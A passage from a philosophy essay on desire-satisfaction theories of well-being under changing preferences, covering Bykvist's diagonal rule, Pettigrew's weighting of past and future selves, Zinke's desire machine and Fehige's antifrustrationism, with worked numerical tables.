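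The marriage case violates Herlitz's condition under the shifting reading. A single person ranks marriage first but, after marrying, ranks single life first, so marriage loses first place because the person chose it. The career case does not violate the condition, because Oxford still ranks first after the philosopher moves there. Herlitz's condition forbids an option from losing first place by being chosen but allows an option to gain first place that way, so it is weaker than the second of the four tests, which rules out both. One marriage case is enough to make the shifting reading unacceptable as a general method, but an actualist who found a way to exclude such cases would satisfy Herlitz's condition and still be unable to advise the philosopher.

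On the fixed reading, "actual" always refers to this world, even when describing what would have happened in another. If the philosopher in fact moved to Oxford, Oxford is better for them than Sweden, and would have been better even if they had become a fiddler, so the ranking no longer varies with the choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz defended a similar approach for preference utilitarianism in a 1996 paper with Jan Österberg.

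That paper distinguishes two versions of a preference-based theory, which helps to explain why someone might find fixed actualism attractive. On the satisfaction version, the combination of wanting something and getting it has value. On the object version, the thing wanted has the value. Someone who takes the second view can use people's wants as a point of view for assessing the world, including situations in which people would no longer have those wants. The wants people actually have are an obvious choice. Producing a new want and satisfying it would then add no value unless people already wanted that to happen.

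Bykvist has two objections to the fixed reading as an account of well-being. The first is that we sometimes compare possible lives for someone who never exists, such as a child a couple could have conceived but didn't. This child has no actual preferences by which to judge those lives. The couple may have preferences about the child's life, but a preference-based theory is supposed to judge a life by the preferences of the person who leads it.

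His other objection concerns people who do exist but might have turned out very differently. If the philosopher is actual, the fixed reading implies that the fiddler's life would have been bad for the fiddler, who loves it, because it applies the philosopher's tastes to that life. The fixed reading thus loses one of the main attractions of a preference-based theory, its ability to follow changes in a person's character.

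The actual-preference standard also gives less help with a decision than its stability suggests. Before choosing, the philosopher doesn't know whether they will be a philosopher or a fiddler. To find out which preferences are the actual ones, they would have to predict their own choice, which brings back the problem about deliberation. They could avoid this by taking "actual preferences" to mean the ones they have when they choose, but then the standard would be their present preferences.

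### Self-endorsing options

An actualist who wants a rule that people can follow might stop looking for the best option and look for one that the person would not rank below any other after taking it. Such an option is self-endorsing, or "ratifiable" in the literature. If *s* is the self who would lead life *l*, then *l* is self-endorsing when *u*(*s*, *l*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *m*) for every available life *m*. Whether an option meets this condition doesn't depend on which option the person takes. Oxford is self-endorsing even if the philosopher goes to Sweden, because the condition concerns what they would prefer if they went to Oxford.

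To apply the rule, we compare the rating that each self gives its own life with the highest rating it gives any alternative.

| Choice | Own life against best alternative | Self-endorsing options |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford or Sweden | Oxford: 0 against −2. Sweden: 8 against 6 | Both |
| Marriage or single life | Marriage: −2 against 0. Single life: 6 against 8 | Neither |
| City, coast or mountains | 2 against 3 in each life | None |
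| Ana's home town or abroad | Home: 0 against −2. Abroad: 6 against 8 | Home only |
| Job 1 or job 2 | Job 1: −20 against −20. Job 2: 20 against 20 | Both |

The career case has two self-endorsing options, so the philosopher can't use the rule to choose between them. Bykvist regards cases like the marriage one, where no option is self-endorsing, as a major problem for the rule, since we want to say that even these cases have a right option. On his ratings, the right option in the marriage case seems to be single life.

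Ana's case is more troubling because the rule does give her a definite answer, and it picks the life she would feel nothing about over the one she would love. The two jobs show the same fault more starkly. An option is self-endorsing if the person who has it won't want to swap it for another, and they may not want to because they are content or because everything looks equally bad to them. The job the embittered man detests therefore counts as self-endorsing, since he doesn't prefer the alternative.

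An option can also create the preferences that endorse it. Suppose an employer gives all new staff a pill that makes them prefer their job to any other. Taking the job would be self-endorsing, however dull or badly paid the work was. If people followed a rule of choosing self-endorsing options, employers would therefore benefit from changing what people want, which is the kind of advantage the fourth test is meant to exclude.

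In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist argues that what people prudentially ought to do depends on how they would feel about a life while leading it, and that how they would have felt about it had they never led it is irrelevant. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single self whose preferences set the standard, because any self we pick would have to judge lives it never leads.

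Bykvist's claim is hard to accept when the person choosing has ideals. Suppose an honest official is offered a post that would gradually make him corrupt, and happy to be so. He is horrified by that life now, and would still be horrified by it if he turned the post down. Bykvist's principle ignores both attitudes in judging what is prudent, because each is about a life the official isn't leading when he holds it. He could still refuse on moral grounds, but many people in his position would also think that the post was bad for them.

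## Can the preferences of all a person's possible selves be combined?

A desire theorist can use the whole attitude grid instead of picking one self to judge every option. Bykvist examines three ways of doing so. Under a column rule, a life's value is the average of the ratings that all the possible selves give it. A row rule counts the attitudes of the self who leads the life, both to that life and to the others, so regret can make a life worse. The diagonal rule, which Bykvist defends, counts only each self's rating of its own life, and these ratings run from the top left of the grid to the bottom right.

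Suppose for now that all the selves use the same scale. Ana could stay in her home town or emigrate, and her grid has the rows (0, −2) and (8, 6). Life at home averages (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4 and life abroad averages (−2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 2, so under the column rule she should stay. The diagonal has 0 for home and 6 for abroad, so under the diagonal rule she should emigrate.

The row rule and the diagonal rule give different results in a grid that Bykvist labels Case 8. He gives no story for it, so suppose Tom can become a teacher or a nurse.

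| | Life as a teacher | Life as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Tom after choosing teaching | 5 | 2 |
| Tom after choosing nursing | 10 | 5 |

In the simplest row rule, a life's value is the rating given by the self who lives it, plus a "regret factor". This factor is that self's rating of its own life minus its highest rating of any life, so it is zero if the self ranks no other life higher. As a teacher, Tom ranks no other life higher, so teaching is worth 5. As a nurse, he rates nursing 5 and teaching 10, so the regret factor is 5 − 10 = −5 and nursing is worth 0. Under the diagonal rule, both lives are worth 5.

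Applied to the earlier grids, the three rules give these values, with the first option's value first.

| Choice | Column average | Simple regret rule | Diagonal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music or sport | 4.5, 6.5 | 6, 9 | 6, 9 |
| Oxford or Sweden | 3, 3 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Marriage or single life | 3, 3 | −4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Ana's home town or abroad | 4, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Job 1 or job 2 | 0, 0 | −20, 20 | −20, 20 |
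| Teaching or nursing | 7.5, 3.5 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

### Letting every self judge every life

A column rule needs a list of the selves whose ratings count. Bykvist argues that the list can't include every logically possible self, because for any self who loves a life there is another who hates it just as much, and their attitudes cancel out. A more natural list contains the selves a person could actually become, but then an extra option can change how two others compare. Suppose that two selves both rate life A at 0 and life B at 20, so B is better. If a third life becomes available, and the self who would lead it rates A at 50 and B at 5, the average for A rises to about 16.7 and the average for B falls to 15. A is now better. Bykvist sees no reason why the ratings of someone the person would become only in a third life should affect how A compares with B.

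A defender could leave out the third self by comparing lives two at a time and counting only the two selves who would lead them. But this brings back the circle of city, coast and mountains. The ratings of the city self and the coast self add up to 5 for the city and 3 for the coast. The coast beats the mountains by 5 to 3, and the mountains beat the city by the same margin.

In the case of the two jobs, the embittered self's ratings cancel out the contented self's, so each column averages zero and the rule treats the jobs as equally good. Bykvist objects that the embittered self's hatred of the second job counts against it, although the man would not hate the job if he took it.

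We could reply by giving extra weight to the self who leads the life. That is enough to put the second job ahead, but it doesn't solve Ana's case. If her own-life rating has *k* times the weight of the other self's rating, life at home is worth (0 × *k* + 8) ÷ (*k* + 1). This is above zero however large *k* is, so the life still counts as good for her even though she would feel nothing for it. We can avoid this result only by giving the other self no weight, which is the diagonal rule.

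### Counting regret

Under the regret rule, adding an option can also change how the others rank. Bykvist imagines a person who, in either of two lives, would be indifferent to the first, rating it 0, and would rate the second 20. But in the second life the person would also long for a third life and rate it 100. The regret factor is then 20 − 100 = −80, so the second life is worth 20 − 80 = −60. The first life is worth −20, because the person leading it would prefer the second. The life the person loves thus comes out bad, and worse than the one they are indifferent to, because of a third life that might not be possible for anyone to lead.

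Bykvist thinks double counting is the more pressing problem, the same fault he finds in subtracting for Ana's regret. He borrows Dennis McKerlie's example of someone who is content with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed their best ideas. That regret seems relevant to how well the person's life has gone, but a rating of the whole life already includes it. The objection also applies to a milder rule that uses regret only to break ties, as between Tom's two careers.

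McKerlie suggests that having frustrated preferences may itself be the harm, whether or not they cause regret. Bykvist replies that someone living the life they rank highest still has many preferences among the lives they didn't get, such as preferring the second-best to the third-best. If those count as frustrated, the person is worse off for missing lives they like less than their own. We could count only preferences for lives the person ranks above their own, but then it is unclear why missing such a life is harmful if it causes no unwanted feelings.

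Another version subtracts the person's rating of every life they would have liked but didn't get. Someone who rates their own life at 10 and nine alternatives at 2 each would score 10 − 18 = −8, despite having the life they like most. Bykvist answers both versions by saying that the absence of a good thing is not itself bad.

### Letting each self judge its own life

The diagonal rule avoids these problems because it values each life only by the attitude of the self who would lead it. A life ranks higher the more that self would favour it and lower the more that self would dislike it, with indifference in between. Each life has the same value whichever option the person chooses, so the rule passes the test of independence. It also can't rank lives in a circle, and city, coast and mountains tie at 2. To keep the rule, Bykvist gives up Dominance, the principle that one life is better than another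 if both selves prefer it.

Voorhoeve gives a reason to think the problem is more serious than this. He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes and values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes and values a person might have. A hedonist who stops liking fish and starts liking steak changes only her limited preferences. She can still compare eating steak while liking steak with eating fish while liking fish, because she ranks both by how much pleasure they give. The difficulty arises when extended preferences change.

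In Voorhoeve's main example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. As an artist, he rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3, partly because he doesn't want to be someone with no appreciation of art. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1. Under the diagonal rule, each life is rated by the self who leads it, so becoming a banker improves Paul's life from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this gives no weight to Paul's wish to keep his values. By this standard, help keeping his interest in art is worth less to him than help becoming a banker, because a banker's preferences would be easier to satisfy.

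Bykvist could reply that the artist's 0.3 is a view about a life the artist would not be leading, and so has no bearing on how good that life is. But Voorhoeve thinks that wanting to keep certain values is part of being committed to a person or a cause. Someone who loves a partner, for example, usually wants to go on loving them. The diagonal rule counts this wish when assessing a life in which the love lasts, but ignores it when assessing a life in which the love ends. It also ignores the honest official's horror at becoming corrupt when assessing the official's corrupt life. The column rule would at least count that horror, but it would also count a bitter man's hatred of a job he never took.

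### Averaging selves over time

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the person making the decision a say alongside the person who will live with it. He looks for a fair way to combine the values of the group formed by the person's past, present and future selves. The expected value of an option *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*s*) × [*α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *αₙUₙ*(*s*)]

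Here *s* is a possible course of events, including how the person's values develop, and the sum runs over all such courses. *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability the person now gives to *s* if they choose *a*. *U*₁(*s*) is how highly the person's first self in *s* values *s*, *U*₂(*s*) is how highly the second self does, and so on. The weights *α* lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ between courses of events.

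Pettigrew averages the values of a person's different selves but uses only the present self's probabilities. He reasons that a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what the person has learned, and that all the selves aim to believe what is true. They have no such common aim in what they value, so a self whose values were left out would have grounds for complaint.

His character Aneri must choose between police training and a job in conservation. She now rates police work at 3, because it would leave her little freedom, and conservation at 5. If she trains for the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If we ignore her past and give her future self a weight of *β*, police work is worth 3(1 − *β*) + 10*β* and conservation is worth 5, so police work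 is the better choice if *β* is greater than 2/7.

The police officer's rating of 1 for conservation doesn't count, because nobody with that attitude exists in the future where Aneri works in conservation. Here Pettigrew agrees with the diagonal rule rather than the column rule. But Aneri's present rating of 3 for police work does count, since her present self is part of both futures.

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from anyone's attitudes than it needs to be. Suppose three friends rate the cinema and darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). A compromise of (6, 1) is poor because (6, 4) is closer to all three. If we measure distance as we would between points on a map, any compromise that is not a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to everybody, and no weighted average does. He defends this measure of distance by deriving it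 from five conditions.

However, the argument is about one fixed group, whereas the police future and the conservation future contain different groups of selves. Applied to each group separately, it shows that the group should use an average, but not how to compare the two averages or which weights to use.

Pettigrew also accepts a version of an objection he credits to Hild, that the ranking can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In an invented example, someone considering adoption expects that, as a parent, they will hope for an outgoing child if the child is quiet and a quiet child if the child is outgoing, without yet knowing which the child is. Suppose the parent will value getting the hoped-for child at 10 and the other at 0, the child is equally likely to be quiet or outgoing, a childless life is worth 3, and only the future self counts. If we describe the outcome simply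 as adopting, the future parent will value it at 5, so adoption is better. If we describe the two kinds of child separately, the parent gets the child they didn't hope for in either case, so adoption is worth 0 and a childless life is better.

Pettigrew removes the ambiguity by describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. But this requires the person to know in advance what they might come to care about.

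### Setting the weights

The theory requires very little of the weights, so Pettigrew discusses separately which ones would be reasonable. To decide how much weight past selves should get, he considers a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed. Some philosophers think the man should respect his earlier values. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. By contrast, he describes a woman who converts after a profound experience in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on the way home. It seems permissible for her to call a priest, because her values really have changed. Pettigrew still allows some weight for past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present one.

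For future selves, he adapts Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about selves with whom we share more memories, beliefs and other mental states. He adds shared values, citing Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who arranges to give his estates to the peasants. The young man makes his wife promise to hold him to this even if he later asks her not to. He becomes conservative and asks her to release him, but Parfit expects us to think that she should keep the promise. In Parfit's view, the older man is in an important sense no longer the person she made it to.

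Pettigrew therefore gives less weight to selves whose values are further from present ones, at least on matters relevant to the decision. Fernando, for example, can bind himself now to donating a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that he will want to keep the money when he retires. If all his selves had equal weight, a sufficiently greedy future self could outweigh his present values. Pettigrew thinks the lower weight given to a greedier self offsets its stronger preference, so Fernando makes the commitment. But that depends on how quickly the weight falls. If the future self values keeping the money a hundred times as much and its weight falls only tenfold, its influence still grows tenfold.

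Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) reverses the example. Fernanda would now prefer to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. The argument from closeness supports buying the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give the retired Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory also allows this. She objects that the theory can accommodate nearly any decision given suitable weights, so it offers limited guidance to someone who has yet to decide. She doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

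Tying the weights to present values also makes the ranking change over time. Suppose Aneri gives her present self a weight of 0.8 and her future self 0.2. Police work is then worth 4.4, less than the 5 for conservation. If she joins the police anyway and looks back on the choice, her present self is the officer. With 0.8 for the officer and 0.2 for her earlier self, police work is worth 8.6. Joining the police reverses the ranking, so the average would fail the test of independence as a measure of which life is better for her. This matters less for Pettigrew's purpose, which is to say how Aneri should decide at the time.

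### Comparing strengths of feeling

All these calculations assume that we can compare the strength of different selves' preferences. Without a common scale, we could halve the athlete's ratings, and music would then win under the diagonal rule.

Bykvist defends such comparisons by pointing out that we make them all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also argues that economists who rely on preferences need them too. On Chisholm's definition of favouring, we can compare how strongly two selves favour their lives by comparing the sizes of their preferences. Economists who refuse to do this can't assess choices where the selves disagree. This shows that economists share the difficulty, but not how to make the comparison.

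The rules also need different amounts of information. Adding 5 to both of the athlete's ratings raises both column averages by 2.5, so the column rule needs a common unit but not a common zero. The diagonal rule also needs a common zero, because adding 5 to the athlete's ratings raises the value of sport but not of music. Pettigrew proves a similar result for his own rule. Changing the zero for Aneri the police officer would raise the value of police work without affecting conservation, since the officer exists in only one future.

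Economists usually measure how strongly a person prefers something by the risks they would take to get it. Voorhoeve sets Paul's best possible life at 1 and his worst at 0. Paul the artist rates his present life at 0.8 because he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. The same procedure gives Paul the banker his own scale from 0 to 1.

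Pettigrew argues that we can't treat the two scales as equivalent by measuring each self against its own extremes. Suppose the artist imagines a life as far below his old worst as his best is above it. His rating for his present life rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although he values that life no more than before. The diagonal rule has a further difficulty, because zero on this scale is the worst life imaginable rather than one the person feels nothing about.

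Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position, with that person's tastes, and asking which position one would prefer. This may be hard to do even with one's own future selves. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand, and the choices for which we need the comparison often involve such experiences.

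Pettigrew's own method compares the change in someone's rating over time with a difference between two ratings at one time. Suppose Aneri now rates being a police officer who eats vanilla ice cream at 3 and being one who eats chocolate at 4. After training, she judges that her rating of police work with chocolate has risen by the gap between those two old ratings, so her new rating is 5. A second judgement of this kind, about a different outcome, fixes both the unit and the zero of her new scale. The method doesn't require measuring feelings from scratch. But Aneri's future self is best placed to make these judgements, because she can remember her old values, and the decision has to be made before that self exists.

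Even without an answer, the diagonal rule can rank lives by sign alone, which settles four of the six choices in the table of values. The other two, music against sport and teaching against nursing, require a comparison of strengths.

### Wants that did not exist before

Bykvist presents the diagonal rule as only one part of a theory of well-being, and admits that it does not settle the value of creating new wants. Every self in the grid has an attitude to every life, so the grid leaves out some cases of new wants. For example, it leaves out someone who has no attitude to a life of playing the fiddle because they have never heard of the instrument.

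Where the grid does apply, the diagonal rule counts the strength of the resulting attitude regardless of how the person acquired it, so it gives the careers adviser full credit for the athlete's 9. Someone who takes the proactive view of desire satisfaction will accept that result, but Bykvist does not argue for that view.

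## Why not change what people want to fit the world?

A careers adviser who steers a young person into sport because of the athlete's high ratings still has to find them a place on a team. It might be easier to leave people's circumstances alone and change their preferences to fit.

### Two ways to satisfy a want

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke examines the two methods on the assumption that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction (preference utilitarianism). If someone prefers an apple to the banana she already has, we could give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If a man is starving, we could feed him or try to make him want to die. Almost everyone would give the apple and the food, but the principle as stated doesn't require them to.

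Zinke rejects the view that only changes to the world should count, and gives two cases in which changing a preference seems right. In the first, a teenager longs to become a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't make the world fit her ambition, so Zinke thinks they should encourage an interest in painting, sport or perhaps punk. In the second, a couple planning their honeymoon can afford only one trip and are determined to go together, but one wants the sea and the other wants the mountains. No destination suits both, so a friend who wants to maximise satisfaction should try to change at least one of their preferences.

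Both cases count against a ban on changing preferences, but they don't show that a new satisfied preference is valuable in itself. Losing her ambition would spare the teenager years of failed auditions. The couple presumably already want a holiday they will both enjoy, so whoever comes to prefer the other's choice satisfies a desire they already had. Someone who holds the reactive view, that only satisfying existing desires can be a benefit, could therefore agree with Zinke about both cases.

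People may also mind having their preferences changed. The teenager may want nobody to interfere with her ambition, and changing it would frustrate this higher-order preference (a preference about her preferences). Zinke replies that we should start at the top of the hierarchy, first removing her wish that nobody interfere and then her ambition, so that removing the ambition frustrates no remaining wish. This procedure would not work on a preference that this very preference be left alone, but Zinke notes that enough new satisfactions elsewhere could outweigh frustrating it.

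Her reply assumes that removing a wish doesn't frustrate it. The teenager might say that she wished for nobody to tamper with her mind, and that her parents did so anyway. If only the wishes that remain after a change count, her objection doesn't count once her parents have removed that wish.

### The desire machine

Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every preference the facts don't satisfy and gives its user the strongest possible preference for everything that is the case. If the Amazon contains an even number of fish, the user strongly wants the number to be even. A utilitarian who accepts changing preferences as well as changing the world would have to connect everybody to the machine. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, even if the machine can only alter existing preferences. She says the rest of her paper won't interest readers who don't mind this result.

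*The Desire Machine* compares a similar device with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience its user likes. Nozick's machine is a standard objection to hedonism, the view that pleasure alone makes a life good. A desire theorist can refuse to use it because most people want real friends and achievements, which it doesn't supply. This reason doesn't apply to the desire machine, whose user really gets everything they want. According to the paper, the user would also lose all motivation to act, since nothing would seem to need changing, and would become lethargic.

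According to the paper, desire theorists have trouble explaining why nobody should enter, because neither obvious way to judge a change of desire works. One way is to use the desires a person has before the change. But people tend to bring about what they desire, so losing a desire makes its object less likely. Giving up the wish to be an astronaut would be a mistake by the child's own desires, and so would most of growing up. This is somewhat overstated, because people sometimes want to lose a desire, as many smokers do. Still, the objection applies to much of growing up, since few children want adult tastes.

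Suppose we instead judge the change by the desires the person has afterwards. Someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking would favour whichever desire they ended up with. It seems reasonable to break the tie in favour of woodworking, because that desire is easier to satisfy. But if desires are better to acquire when they are easier to satisfy, the best are those the world already satisfies, and these are the only desires the machine gives people. Bykvist's diagonal rule, which values each life by the attitude of the self who would lead it, seems to give the same result, because the machine's user would favour their own life as strongly as anyone could.

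One defence is to allow only changes that make a person's desires more coherent, for example by removing conflicts between them. This would rule out the machine, which replaces so many desires at once that the new set isn't a coherent extension of the old one. *The Desire Machine* raises three problems. Observation gives us new information to fit our beliefs to, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. The coherence requirement also can't explain why it is appropriate for a five-year-old to grow up to have very different desires, yet it would allow Stalin to form a desire to send his enemies to Siberia, given his other desires. And even if coherence shows that people shouldn't enter the machine, they would still be better off inside it, so a desire theorist would have to explain how it could be imprudent to do what is best for oneself.

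The paper's own solution is to give satisfied desires more weight the more fitting they are, much as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. The machine's user wants every injustice that occurs. These desires are unfitting, so satisfying them adds little to the user's well-being. What is fitting can vary between individuals, as it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. But it does not depend on what a person actually wants, and the paper accepts that this departs from pure subjectivism.

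Weighting may not be enough to keep people out of the machine because, on the paper's view, satisfying an unfitting desire can still do some good. Suppose an ordinary life contains 200 satisfied desires of strength 5, each with a weight of 0.8. Its value is 200 × 5 × 0.8 = 800. If the machine supplies 100,000 desires of strength 10, each with a weight of 0.01, its user's life is worth 100,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 10,000. To avoid this result, the theory has to give trivial desires no weight or limit their total value. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such desires are a problem for desire theories generally, which need some principle for adding up satisfactions.

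### Rawls, Barry and Goodin

The political philosopher John Rawls made an earlier version of the complaint in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), where he proposed comparing people's shares of goods such as rights and income instead of their satisfaction. In a passage Zinke quotes, Rawls says that if satisfaction is all that matters, we must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and to give up attachments and loyalties when doing so promises a more satisfying life.

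*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* illustrates the point with a pill for someone who is already happy. The pill would make them abandon their career, goals and loved ones, but they would be more satisfied over their lifetime. If more satisfaction is always better for a person, they would be better off taking the pill. The essay argues that taking it could be worse for them if they would rather keep their present attachments.

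A utilitarian could reply that people would be less satisfied if they constantly checked whether their loyalties were beneficial, so the principle may give them a reason not to check. This is a fair answer to the worry that utilitarians must be disloyal friends, but it doesn't change what the principle implies about the pill, or about someone who secretly puts it in a friend's drink.

Brian Barry responded to Rawls in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989). Barry is neutral about creating satisfied desires, so he gives the pill no credit for the new satisfactions it brings. He gives the example of the film *Oh, God! You Devil*, in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil gives him the body and career of a famous rock star, while someone else takes over his old life, including his house and marriage. The songwriter complains that this isn't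 what he bargained for. Barry thinks he is absolutely right, because he wanted everything to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

Although the songwriter's wants haven't changed, the case helps to explain what is wrong with the pill. Much of what people want is success in their own projects, alongside the people they already love, and a successful life of some other kind doesn't give them that.

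In his reply, *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), Goodin objects to maximising want-satisfaction for its own sake because this treats wants as if they had moral claims of their own. Wants belong to particular people, and he thinks preference utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go. He also compares creating wants with creating people, since we can add satisfaction to the world by giving someone a new want and meeting it, or by having a child and making the child happy.

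Goodin mentions that maximising average instead of total utility would also stop such additions from counting. He considers this more arbitrary than Barry's solution, because the only reason to prefer the average seems to be that it protects people who already exist. Averaging over wants instead of people would also reward getting rid of unsatisfied wants. Someone with ten equally strong wants, six of them satisfied, could raise their average satisfaction from 60% to 100% by losing the other four.

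Goodin's emphasis on people is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to say about the pill. Someone who takes it is still a particular person, whose new projects go well and whose new desires are satisfied. If their life has nevertheless gone worse, we must be judging it by something other than their current wants, perhaps the ones they gave up. Creating wants also differs importantly from creating people, because someone who might acquire a new want, unlike a child who is never conceived, already exists and may object.

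### Parfit's addiction case

Parfit's example of the addictive drug shows how much a theory's conclusions can depend on which desires it adds up. Suppose a person has a desire of strength 10 for a dose each morning and always satisfies it. On a theory that sums satisfactions and frustrations, the addiction contributes 10 × 365 = 3,650 a year. After a hundred days, it would make up for the frustration of an ambition of strength 1,000.

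Parfit contrasts this with a theory that counts only global desires, which Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes as desires about one's whole life or a large part of it. Wanting a dose this morning isn't a global desire, so none of the 3,650 desires counts. Most people also have a global desire not to be addicted, and if that desire counts, the injection makes their lives worse.

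The figure of 3,650 also depends on when a desire counts as satisfied. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only while the person has it and is getting what they want, and he measures how long that lasts. Suppose the addict wakes up wanting to be having the injection right then, has to wait ten minutes for it, and still wants it during the minute it takes. If frustration is also counted by the minute, ten minutes of it outweigh one minute of satisfaction, and the drug does harm. But the summing theory still has a problem, because we can imagine a drug that produces the desire only once the injection has begun.

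Heathwood doesn't discuss Parfit's case in that paper, but he considers a milder one. After watching late-night infomercials, someone wants nothing more than a vacuum device for cutting hair. Heathwood expects the desire to disappear once the device arrives, in which case getting it is no benefit. If the buyer is glad to have it and still wants it, Heathwood thinks it does benefit them, because coming from advertising doesn't by itself make a desire defective. The purchase could still be bad for them overall if they couldn't afford it.

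A theory that counts only global desires handles Parfit's drug because the drug leaves the person's view of their life unchanged. The desire machine changes that view too, so its user wants their whole life to be exactly as it is. If we use the global desires people have after a change, life in the machine gets the highest possible score. If we use their earlier ones, the theory has the same trouble with growing up as any other standard based on earlier desires.

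### Valuing what people want

Some philosophers object that the desire machine produces satisfaction without producing anything people cared about. Someone who wants the rainforests to survive wants the trees to stay standing, and a machine that made the person indifferent to them wouldn't help.

This fits the object reading of preference utilitarianism, which values the thing wanted and not the satisfaction of the want. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Rabinowicz defends the object reading and Österberg defends the satisfaction reading. They connect their disagreement with two ways of being impartial. A participant imagines being each person in turn and takes on that person's preferences, so whatever the person wants comes to seem attractive. A benevolent spectator stands back from everyone's concerns and wishes people well, without necessarily wanting what they want.

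Rabinowicz gives the example of a considered preference that the rainforests survive even if we stopped caring about them. On his view, their survival would still be valuable then, although it wouldn't satisfy anyone's preference. Making people indifferent to the forests therefore wouldn't remove the reason to protect them.

The object reading may not be enough to rule out the drug and the machine. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, explains that the two readings may agree completely about how well off a person is. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance and does. On the object reading, dancing is good for him because he wants to dance. On the satisfaction reading, which van Weelden calls the combo view, the combination of wanting to dance and dancing is good for him. Either way, he is better off by the same amount.

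The same applies to the addict. If a desire makes its object valuable, each injection is valuable because the addict wants it, so the object reading also adds 3,650 a year. Rabinowicz avoids this result with the fixed reading of "actual" discussed earlier, which judges every situation by the preferences people actually have. That reading has a further difficulty here, because if everyone enters the machine, their actual preferences will be for the world exactly as it is. To condemn the machine, Rabinowicz would need to use the preferences people had before they entered.

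In their review, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) question whether the object reading is a form of utilitarianism. Utilitarians care about how well sentient beings fare, but on the object reading a world with no sentient beings could be valuable if we preferred it. McNaughton and Garrard also doubt that the spectator's detachment supports the satisfaction reading. If a spectator has stopped caring about everything people want, it is unclear why he should still care whether they get it. They think concern for people's welfare is a better reason to value satisfaction.

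### Extra wants that add nothing

The philosopher Christoph Fehige still measures how well things go by satisfaction and frustration, but he holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Creating a new want and satisfying it is therefore not a gain. He argues for this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, an essay in *Preferences* (1998), which he edited with Ulla Wessels. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

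Promises seem to work the same way. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra ones just so we can keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, which discusses reasons for creating people, points out that wanting "if *p*, then *q*" to be true is logically equivalent to wanting to avoid *p* without *q*. By the same logic, the goal "if someone has a want, it is satisfied" amounts to avoiding unsatisfied wants, which we can do by satisfying a want or by making sure that nobody has it. The essay criticises the corresponding view about people as purely negative, since it gives us reasons to avoid bad lives but no reason to want good ones for their own sake.

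On a simple numerical version of Fehige's view, a satisfied want contributes 0, and a frustrated want of strength *w* contributes −*w*. The addict's daily dose and the machine's satisfied wants about fish and dinosaurs therefore add nothing.

Removing wants is a different case. Suppose Zinke's teenager has an unsatisfied want of strength 8 for a singing career and a satisfied want of strength 5 for her friends' company. The table compares several ways of helping her. She keeps her friends in every case, and the machine is assumed to give her 100 satisfied wants of strength 10.

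| What happens | Sum over her resulting wants | Fehige's view | Her present wants held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −3 | −8 | −3 |
| She gets a singing career | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| She loses the want to sing | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| She wants to paint instead, equally strongly, and does | 13 | 0 | −3 |
| She loses all her wants | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| She enters the machine | 1,000 | 0 | −3 |

On Fehige's view, the new want to paint and the machine's hundred wants add nothing to her score. But removing the want to sing raises it by 8, as much as giving her the career would. Losing all her wants would be as good for her as having them all satisfied. Almost everyone has some frustrated wants, so the machine would also be better for nearly all of us than our current lives. Antifrustrationism therefore only partly passes the fourth test, which rules out credit for merely making people's wants easier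 to satisfy.

A defender could say that the teenager's ambition remains frustrated even after she loses it, because at fifteen she wanted to be singing at thirty and she won't be. This requires counting past wants, with the difficulties described earlier, but it would reduce the benefit of removing an ambition she already has. Parents who instead prevented the ambition, by making sure their daughter never heard any music, would spare her the same frustration, and the principle would still count that benefit in full.

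### A rule against changing wants

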